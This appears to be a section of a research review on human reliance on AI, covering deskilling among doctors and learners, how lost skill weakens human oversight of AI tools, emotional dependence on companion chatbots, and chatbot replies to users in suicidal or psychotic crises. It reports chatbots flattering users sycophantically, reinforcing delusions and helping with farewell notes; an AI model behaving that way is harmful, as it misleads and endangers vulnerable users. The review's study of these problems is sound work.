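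A related difficulty, called the out-of-the-loop problem, is that people who have only been supervising an automated system perform worse when they suddenly have to take control. One reason is lost skill, and another is lost situation awareness, the knowledge of what is happening at that moment. The driver of an automated train may have to take the controls without having followed the train's speed or the last few signals. Even a fully skilled person can lose situation awareness during a single shift, so practice alone does not prevent the problem. Researchers have linked it to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

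### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling among experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. The centres used the tool only on some dates, so doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared these with examinations from the three months before the tool arrived. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without the tool fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4%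 (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The study cannot establish that AI caused the fall, because other things changed between the two periods it compared. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, who may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that other measures, including the number of advanced adenomas found per examination, did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could have missed a substantial decline in finding them.

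Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They still did 47% of their examinations without AI after its introduction, so they had not stopped practising. They also averaged almost 28 years' experience, and Budzyń and colleagues argue, when ruling out other trends, that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. The researchers suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when working without it. That would be closer to a habit of dependence than a loss of skill, and it might pass once the AI was gone.

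In a Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. They measured how often each doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 mm. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The rates for the seven inexperienced doctors were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. However, some of the inexperienced doctors with low rates did few examinations in the last phase, and there was almost no change from the first phase to the last in a model that allowed for differences between doctors. The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, but they neither gained nor lost measurable skill.

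Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided performance. If both results are right, the loss of skill may be temporary. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians, whom the tool had not helped, may never have relied on it much. The trial followed them for about a year. It was too small to rule out a modest loss, and it had no comparison group that never used AI, so growing experience could have hidden a loss.

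Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on their study, calls this a reassuring signal, although doctors may simply have improved with time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

Other evidence from clinics comes mainly from staff accounts. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) followed the introduction of an AI system that plans radiotherapy. Staff said they had become less sharp at manual planning and quality checks, and some began deferring to the AI even when their experience suggested otherwise. The researchers also asked a couple of planners to work without the AI, but this informal exercise cannot show how much skill they had lost or why.

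### Students and programmers

People who are still learning face a different risk, since AI may do the work that would have taught them the skill. This risk is easier to study because researchers can randomly give some learners access to AI and then test every learner without it.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a guarded version that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of full solutions, and some without AI. Compared with the group without AI, grades on the practice problems were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the guarded one. When the researchers took the AI away, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without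 AI. The guarded version largely avoided this harm.

The experiment is good evidence that access to the ordinary chatbot caused the lower scores, but pupils took the test in the same 90-minute session, so the results don't show whether the effect lasts. Missed practice may also be only part of the explanation, because some pupils may have learned the chatbot's mistakes. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, most pupils with the ordinary chatbot just asked for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time.

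*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar test with 52 mostly junior software developers. All knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and a randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the code. On a quiz soon afterwards, taken without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on debugging (finding and explaining errors in code). Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, suggests that the unaided developers learned from the extra errors they had to fix.

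Some of the developers who used AI learned much more than others. The seven who asked the assistant only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, nearly the same as the group without AI, while the four who had it write all their code averaged 39%. Shen and Tamkin did not assign developers to these approaches, so the more motivated ones may have chosen to ask conceptual questions. The groups were also very small, and the quiz came too soon to show whether the difference would last.

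Two other experiments found similar losses:

- Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, followed 55 computing students for two days. Students with ChatGPT wrote better code than students who could only search the web (89% against 69%), but remembered less about the tasks 48 hours later (39% against 52%). This was a test of memory, which is only part of programming skill.
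- Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems. In their second and better-controlled experiment, with 585 people, those who had just lost access to AI solved 71% of the final problems, against 77% for those who never had it. People who had mainly asked for answers did worst, at 65%. Nobody forgets fractions in a quarter of an hour, so missed practice or reduced effort is a likelier explanation than lost skill.

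AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3%. A week later their lead was 3.9 points, which could be due to chance. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, which is modest but larger than most educational interventions achieve.

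The few students who used the AI only to write for them submitted much better essays at first, but had lost that advantage a week later when they wrote unaided. They had chosen to use AI this way, so the comparison is weak evidence of cause. Contractor and Reyes review six experiments that provide stronger evidence. Researchers steered randomly chosen learners towards using the same AI more like a tutor, and later test scores rose in four of the experiments.

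The longest study of learners found the largest losses. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) analysed 30 months of records for 26,811 secondary-school pupils in one Chinese county. It compared changes in pupils' results after they started using AI with changes among pupils who never did. Homework scores rose by 18%, and the average time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. But scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months, and scores in the high-school and college entrance exams were 18% to 24% lower after about two years.

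Pupils chose whether and when to start using AI, so the estimate is right only if users and non-users would otherwise have progressed at the same rate. A pupil who is losing interest in school might both start using AI and do worse in exams. Still, about four-fifths of the AI users finished their homework so quickly that they had probably handed it to the AI, and the losses were concentrated among them. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users had similar exam results.

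This may help explain why Contractor and Reyes found a benefit. Their students all had the same study period and nearly all used most of it, so those with AI spent less time writing and used the time they saved to read and search. The Chinese pupils, by contrast, could stop as soon as they finished their homework.

### The calculator objection

Losing a skill may be harmless if the tool that replaces it is always there. Many people who own a calculator have forgotten how to do long division and are no worse off. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* gives this objection some support, reporting that a person and an AI together are often more capable than the person was before, and that pooled research on earlier technologies mostly contradicts fears of deskilling.

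A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, so nobody has to check its arithmetic. Most mistakes come from pressing the wrong key, and a rough estimate is enough to catch them. People who use calculators can safely forget long division as long as they can still estimate. When an AI tool misses a bleed on a scan, however, its result looks just like a correct one, and only someone who can read the scan will notice. Bastani and colleagues argue that learning matters for the same reason, because generative AI makes mistakes and its users have to check what it produces.

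Even then, deskilling does not always leave people worse off. Suppose a tool misses 10 bleeds in every 100 and the radiologist catches six of those, so four go unnoticed. Some years later a better tool misses only five, but the radiologist has lost some skill and catches two of them. Three bleeds now go unnoticed, so patients are better off. The lost skill can leave patients worse off than they were originally if the tool gets worse, perhaps because the hospital buys a new scanner whose images the tool handles badly. If the tool misses 10 bleeds again and the radiologist still catches only 40% of them, six will go unnoticed instead of four.

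The objection is therefore strongest where nobody has to judge the tool's output or take over when it fails. In colonoscopy, a doctor still has to guide the camera and examine whatever the tool marks. Doctors in the Polish centres detected adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. The difference could be due to chance or to the change in patients, but there is no sign that using the tool made up for any loss of skill.

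A hospital could also use a second AI system to check the first, so that the radiologist would need less skill. That might work, but it would replace human oversight.

### What deskilling does to oversight

If using AI erodes an overseer's expertise, any safeguard that relies on that expertise becomes weaker, and the usual measures of over-reliance may not reveal the change. A radiologist who has lost skill will be right less often before seeing the AI's answer, and relative self-reliance (RSR) leaves those extra failures out. An invented example shows the effect:

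| | Before using the tool | After years of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs from the tool | 100 | 100 |
| Cases the radiologist would have read correctly alone | 80 | 60 |
| Share of those in which the radiologist resists the tool (RSR) | 65% | 65% |
| Wrong outputs rejected as a result | 52 | 39 |

The radiologist now stops 13 fewer errors but does not seem to rely on the tool more than before. Cases of over-reliance have even fallen from 28 to 21, because there are fewer wrong outputs that the radiologist could have rejected.

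Good performance with AI can also hide a loss of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people scored higher while using AI than they did afterwards on their own. Those who had asked the AI for help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, though the people who asked may have been weaker to start with. A hospital that measures only the joint accuracy of its radiologists and their AI tool will not know how well the radiologists could oversee the tool.

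The risk may be greater for future overseers than for present ones. A senior radiologist who learned to read scans before the tool arrived may lose that skill, but a trainee who starts with the tool may never acquire it. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's study fell furthest behind in debugging, a skill they would need to check code written by AI. If such gaps persist, organisations that rely on senior staff to catch AI errors may eventually run short of people who can do so.

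*AI as Teammate* considers deskilling the simplest of these training problems to treat in principle, by restoring the practice that AI displaced. The Polish doctors' results are a reason for caution, because their detection rate fell even though they did nearly half of their examinations without AI. For learners, the remedy with better evidence is a tool that gives hints and explanations before answers.

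Nobody has measured how well overseers detect errors over many years of working with AI. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a study that could. Researchers would assess a team's expertise before it started using AI, track how much its members practised and how much they relied on the AI, and test how well they found errors unaided, including some that could be planted. Waiting for real failures would be less informative, because a difficult case or a change to the system can cause both the failure and the overseer's poor performance.

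## Emotional dependence on chatbots

Researchers have to define and measure emotional dependence on chatbots differently from over-reliance on advice and loss of skill. Those two problems show up as errors, such as accepting a wrong diagnosis or failing a test one would once have passed, but a person can depend on a chatbot emotionally without making any errors.

Emotional reliance on AI is common. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults before a trial and found that about a third had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. Most had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than companion products.

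### Comfort has no wrong answer

Suppose a lonely man tells his chatbot that he has had a bad day, and it replies that the day sounds exhausting. Over-reliance on advice requires a wrong or harmful output. This reply is neither wrong nor harmful, and he would gain nothing by rejecting it.

Hours of use would be easy to measure, but nobody knows where to set the limit. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, point out that it would mean deciding how much emotional support from an AI is too much. They look at the kind of reliance instead, and treat it as over-reliance when it becomes compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing. For the lonely man, this could mean the following:

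- Compulsive: he keeps going back to the chatbot at three in the morning, although he wants to sleep.
- Exclusive: he turns to the chatbot in place of other people, or comes to believe that nothing else can comfort him.
- Autonomy-reducing: he lets the chatbot settle questions he would once have settled himself, such as whether he is right to be angry with his brother.

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish these behaviours from what they call relational harm, meaning bad consequences that arise within or through the relationship with the AI. Someone can rely on a chatbot too much without visible harm, and a cruel reply can hurt a first-time user who does not rely on it. The second premise of the case for oversight is that over-reliance does harm. If harm were part of the definition of over-reliance, this premise would be true by definition and no evidence could count against it.

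In practice, the behaviours and harms are not fully separated, because the list of harms includes "dependency" and "autonomy loss", which are hard to tell apart from the behaviours supposed to lead to them.

### Counting cases

Nguyen and colleagues applied their scheme to conversations that users of two companion services, Character.AI and Replika, had donated to an earlier study. They removed transcripts that consisted only of role-playing stories, which left 114 transcripts from 110 adults. Three to five people read each transcript and marked any instances of 14 behaviours related to over-reliance and 35 kinds of harm.

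At least one of the behaviours appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Five conversations contained about 60% of all the marked messages. Some of the behaviours were much more common than others:

| Behaviour | Conversations, out of 114 |
|---|---|
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 58 (51%) |
| Sharing details of one's private life | 35 (31%) |
| Trusting the AI's personal advice | 22 (19%) |
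| Depending on the AI for comfort | 16 (14%) |
| Letting the AI judge emotional matters | 13 (11%) |
| Claiming that only the AI can meet a need | 5 (4%) |
| Expressing no need to talk to other people | 5 (4%) |
| Returning compulsively | 1 (1%) |

The 63.2% figure is not an estimate of how many users over-rely on their chatbots. One user was counted as treating the AI as a genuine companion after asking it for a story about its life as a spy. Nguyen and colleagues say that companionship and disclosure are not harmful in themselves but become more worrying when they recur together. Compulsion and exclusivity, two of the three signs of over-reliance in their definition, were rare.

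Observable harm appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%). Most of it was negative emotion, some of it in reaction to clumsy replies. One man became furious when Replika responded to the news of his wife's affair by asking his name. Half of the 12 conversations included "dependency" as a harm, so over-reliance and harm overlap partly by definition.

Donated transcripts also have gaps that could hide the most serious cases. People who give researchers their private chats may differ from those who refuse. The transcripts contain only what users typed, so they don't show that a man has stopped calling his friends unless he mentions it. Among the 63 donors whose files had usable dates, half had chat histories spanning about two and a half hours or less, which is far too short to reveal a compulsive habit. The transcripts also cannot establish whether the reliance caused the harm.

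Public records of AI failures have the opposite bias, because they mostly contain cases serious enough to attract attention. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 types of failure and places 54 (7.8%) under "unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency". In 49 of these, the user took part at every step, as in a conversation, and some of these users died by suicide. In the other five, the system did more on its own. One involved a Tesla driver who had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was engaged before a fatal crash.

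The category thus combines emotional dependence with failures of supervision that are more like the radiologist's missed bleed. Wang and colleagues warn that they counted only what people reported, so their figures don't measure how often such failures happen. The lonely man's case would probably never enter such a database.

### A month of assigned conversations

Experiments can separate the effects of a chatbot from the circumstances of the people who use it. In the best-known one, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also assigned the type of conversation, which could be personal, impersonal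 or on any subject the participant liked.

The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. They found no significant effect of the assigned voice or topic on any of these. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse results, whichever group they were in.

Only the first of these findings comes from random assignment. The trial did not assign how much people used the chatbot, and someone whose relationship broke up in the second week might both talk to it more and feel lonelier. Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' scores at the start, but this does not remove the effect of events during the month. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the results are weak evidence about someone who talks for three hours every night. The trial also had no group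 without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT at all made people more or less lonely.

The trial's later finding that voice chatbots had no significant effect on loneliness is more reliable than the claim, made in some accounts, that they made people less lonely. That claim comes from a March 2025 version of the paper, in which Fang and colleagues compared people who had used a chatbot for equal lengths of time. Voice users tended to spend longer than text users (5.6 or 6.2 minutes a day, depending on the voice, against 4.4), so a text user who matched a typical voice user's six minutes was keener than the average text user. Matching people on time spent therefore undoes part of the randomisation.

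### How comfort could turn into dependence

Researchers have proposed several features of chatbots that might encourage dependence. Together they suggest a loop:

1. A lonely or upset person opens a chatbot, which is available at any hour.
2. The chatbot agrees with them, so they feel understood with little effort.
3. It remembers what they have told it and talks like a person, so it begins to seem like a friend.
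4. The next time they are upset they turn to the chatbot first, and they see less of other people.
5. They become lonelier, or find other people harder work, and go back to the chatbot.

Constant availability has the least experimental support. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, an article from the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes the appeal of a companion that never tires and asks for nothing in return. It reports on a two-year study led by Aalto University, which found that such companions may comfort people at first but can draw them away from human relationships. The main trials have compared styles of chatbot or kinds of conversation, not levels of availability. Researchers could test the effect of availability by closing a chatbot at night for a randomly chosen half of its users.

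There is stronger evidence for human-like cues. In their main trial, Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 people talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the AI by adjusting a language model's internal activity. These ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and acted eager for a relationship. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and acted interested in the user.

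People who talked to the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Yet they gradually lost interest in the conversations. People initially rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but the difference fell to 4 points by the twentieth session. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Across all versions, 23% of participants showed this pattern, and the warmer versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people.

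These are mild signs of attachment. Sadness rose most in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI, but people may miss any daily routine that is ending. Warmth had no detectable effect on participants' emotional health or social lives after four weeks. More warmth also did not always lead to more attachment, since the moderately warm version had the strongest effects and the warmest one put people off.

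A chatbot's memory seems to matter less than one might expect. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave half of the participants an AI that could draw on their earlier conversations. People clearly noticed the difference and saw the AI with memory as slightly more like a friend, but memory had little effect on most other outcomes. A month of short conversations may be too little to show the effects of a chatbot that remembers years of someone's life.

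*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial of sycophancy, defined as actively affirming the user's views and reasoning. The 1,364 American participants either had no AI or discussed personal dilemmas with one that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

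By the end of the study, people with the agreeable AI were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this was because friends seemed less understanding than the AI. People felt increasingly understood by the chatbot even though it kept no memory between sessions, which is further evidence that memory is not essential.

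In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, not that its advice was the most useful. This is a problem for plans that rely on users to protect themselves by choosing a chatbot's style, because most would choose the one that made their friends seem less satisfying.

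### Displacement of other people

The last part of the loop, in which the chatbot takes the place of human company, has some experimental support. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants and blocked their access to more than thirty such tools. A randomly chosen group stopped for two weeks and the rest for one day. The support comes from an unexpected group, because most participants had used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

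Compared with the one-day group, those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect) and met more people in person. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a further survey. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help that they would normally have sought from AI. The longer break did not change participants' mood or general well-being.

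The experiment shows that AI can displace human contact even when nobody uses it for comfort. It is weaker evidence about emotional over-reliance, partly because all the participants had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which would tend to exclude the people most attached to it. They also knew the experiment was about going without AI, which may have influenced how they rated their social lives. The lonely man might respond differently, since taking away his chatbot would not by itself give him someone to ring.

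Evidence on users of companion chatbots covers longer periods but comes from surveys. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, users who were more socially involved with chatbots spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. However, all three measurements came from the same survey, so the order of events is unclear. People who were already losing touch with friends may have turned to chatbots instead.

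Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots, and using chatbots may make them lonelier. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a study that questioned people every four months. Those who felt more emotionally isolated at one point used chatbots more for social purposes at the next, and increased use was followed by greater isolation. This pattern is what we would expect if each caused the other, but a worsening situation at home could also produce it.

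### Relief from loneliness

There is also good evidence that chatbots can comfort people, at least for a while. In experiments described in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, lonely people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. It helped about as much as talking to another person. An ordinary AI assistant helped only slightly, and YouTube, video games and social media did little.

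The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) specifies that the other person was a stranger. It also describes a study in which texting daily with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. In another study, college students given a wellness-oriented AI companion for six weeks reported better emotional and general well-being than students without one.

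The benefit may last for months in some groups. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that severely lonely students in China who talked regularly to Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months. This is hard to reconcile with the simple view that companion chatbots make lonely people lonelier.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what the chatbot replaces. Talking to an AI companion compares well with an evening of watching videos, but less well with regular contact with another person. The effect on the lonely man could therefore depend on what the chatbot replaced, which in his case was his friends rather than television.

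### Two hard cases

A woman who cannot leave home because of illness might talk to a chatbot every day and feel better for it. Any limit based on hours would count her as over-reliant, but whether she meets Nguyen and colleagues' threshold depends on other details. Her daily use is not compulsive if she can skip a day without distress, and she may still make all her own decisions. Exclusivity is harder to judge, since she may talk only to the chatbot because nobody else comes. It seems unreasonable to call this over-reliance unless she starts turning down human contact. Nguyen and colleagues raise a similar concern about labelling people who have few other sources of support.

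Research does not settle whether chatbots are good for isolated people. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) describes AI companions as highly useful for them, but adds that heavy, emotionally dependent use can worsen loneliness, particularly in those without strong human support. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. Intense use was associated with lower well-being among people who had few friends or relatives to confide in, especially if they came for companionship. But intense users who found their use meaningful, or took pride in it, scored well on well-being.

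The woman's report that she feels better is some evidence, but it is not conclusive. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial also felt better straight after talking to the warmer versions, but had no lasting gain in emotional health. Her response when a neighbour offers to visit would be more informative.

A man who opens a chatbot twice a month might one evening describe a quarrel, ask whether he should leave his partner, and do what it tells him. His use would be neither compulsive nor exclusive, and measures of time spent would not identify him. But he would have handed over a major decision about his life, which reduces his autonomy. Some of the donated conversations came close to this. One woman told her chatbot that she would hold it responsible if she and her boyfriend broke up and everything went badly.

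His case resembles over-reliance on advice, except that nobody can check whether the advice was right, so the test is how he reached the decision. Asking for another opinion and weighing it is sensible, whether it comes from a friend or a chatbot. But the chatbot has only his account of the quarrel, and if it is sycophantic it may repeat the view he already held. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people were more likely to say they would act on advice from the agreeable AI than on advice from the other two.

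Nguyen and colleagues' approach suits him less well than the housebound woman. They recommend that companies respond to recurring patterns rather than isolated signs, which makes sense if most isolated signs are harmless. But deferring to a chatbot even once may have serious consequences.

Both cases are hard for an overseer to assess. A company that monitored hours of use would flag the woman and miss the man. Reading their messages would help, but might not show whether she has anyone else to talk to, or whether he had thought the matter through before he asked.

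## Suicidal crises, delusions and the question of cause

Some chatbot users are in more immediate danger than the lonely man. They may be thinking of suicide, or have symptoms of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (an extreme and often sleepless high). News stories about them tend to run together three claims, each of which could be true without the others:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that falls short |
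|---|---|---|
| People in crisis use chatbots | Counts from chat logs, or surveys of people in crisis | A few news stories, which do not show how common this is |
| Chatbots respond badly to them | Real or realistic conversations, scored against clinical standards | A count of users in crisis |
| Chatbots cause or worsen the crisis | A comparison with similar people who used no chatbot, or a safer one | A bad reply, or a death that followed a conversation |

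### How many users are in crisis

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In October 2025 the company estimated how often ChatGPT's users showed signs of three problems:

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
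| Possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had an estimated 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people and 0.07% about 560,000. By September 2026 it had more than a billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The company does not appear to have published newer percentages, and it warned that the old ones might change materially as its methods improved, so multiplying them by the new total would only produce a guess.

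Other accounts sometimes misquote the figures. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.15% as the share of users with signs of severe distress, including both suicidal thoughts and delusions, but OpenAI's 0.15% covers only suicidal planning or intent. The three percentages also can't be added to get a total, because some users belong to more than one group. The share in at least one group is between 0.15% and 0.37%.

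Rare events are hard to count. Suppose that 100 messages in every million show signs of psychosis or mania, and that software detects 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other messages, it will produce about 100 false alarms, so more than half of its flags will be mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. The software can also miss people who hide their distress or describe it indirectly.

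The estimates show that many people in crisis use ChatGPT, but not that such people are more common among its users than elsewhere. In 2023, about one in 20 American adults (12.8 million) seriously considered suicide. That is far higher than OpenAI's 0.15%, but it covers thoughts over a year, whereas OpenAI counted explicit signs in one week's conversations.

### How chatbots respond

Recent models respond to people in crisis much better than those from 2024 and early 2025. The broadest independent test comes from Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour. Its results, published in August 2026, cover more than 50,000 conversations between simulated users and 77 versions of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. The 157 simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined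 with more than 30 clinical experts.

The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they encouraged contact with other people more often than older models did. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model. Three older models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5) did so in 69% to 82%.

Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, because the companies no longer offered them in their consumer apps, which may have had extra safeguards. This difference seems to matter little for current models, whose consumer versions were not generally safer apart from showing banners with crisis resources. Transluce also designed many of its simulated users to be difficult, so the 36% is not an estimate of how often real conversations go wrong.

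Many of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about themselves, and a few helped draft farewell notes. In *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026), Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said that models are not good at detecting distress in such requests.

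Other tests also found that chatbots handle indirect signs worse than open ones. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a benchmark from the company Mpathic, for which 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide. Six major models generally handled explicit risk better than unclear cases, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest. In an earlier benchmark on delusions, which Diel and colleagues review, chatbots were more likely to reinforce a delusion when the user only hinted at it.

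In October 2026, Nix (2026) reported in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* that chatbots recognise distress well but often do not refer users to support. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, describes what appears to be the same test, by the company Scale AI. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised the distress but made no referral in about 35% of test conversations (not 35% of chatbots, as the headline says). The problem was worst in longer exchanges, where the models tended to offer sympathy instead of a referral.

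This seems to conflict with the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, in which an expert panel credited ChatGPT and Gemini with responding quickly when users disclosed distress and sharing reliable resources. Both findings could be right if the chatbots respond well when a user first discloses distress but less well later in the conversation.

In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that after a long conversation a model could give an answer that went against its safeguards. The company later estimated that its October 2025 models remained more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes a test of nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Risk tended to build up over several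 turns, so a test that scores only the first reply would miss much of it.

OpenAI's own results depend heavily on who does the scoring. Its automated test put the October 2025 version of GPT-5 at 92% compliance with the company's standards in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, up from 27% for the August version. Clinicians who compared the October version with the older GPT-4o found only 39% fewer undesirable replies on this subject, and 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm. The two comparisons use different older models, so their figures need not match. In roughly a quarter of cases, the clinicians also disagreed about whether a reply was acceptable.

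### Reverse causation and the missing comparison group

Better replies should reduce any harm that chatbots do, but tests of those replies cannot measure that harm. Diel and colleagues point out that a real user may ignore a bad reply, and that most tests start a new conversation without the history a regular user would have. A death that follows months of conversations does not by itself show that the conversations caused it.

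One difficulty is reverse causation. Feeling suicidal may lead people to talk to a chatbot for hours, in which case heavy use and crises would go together even if the chatbot had no effect. Diel and colleagues describe a study of 3,843 adolescents, questioned twice, in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This is evidence for reverse causation in common problems, but weak evidence about rare crises, which an average over thousands of teenagers could easily hide.

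The other difficulty is the lack of a comparison group. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at roughly nine deaths per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 90,000 of ChatGPT's billion weekly users would die by suicide every year even if the chatbot made no difference. Its users are not typical of the world's population, so this is only a rough guide. But we would expect a long list of people who died by suicide after using ChatGPT whether the chatbot raises the risk, lowers it or does neither. Telling these apart requires comparing the suicide rate among users with the rate among similar people who don't use it.

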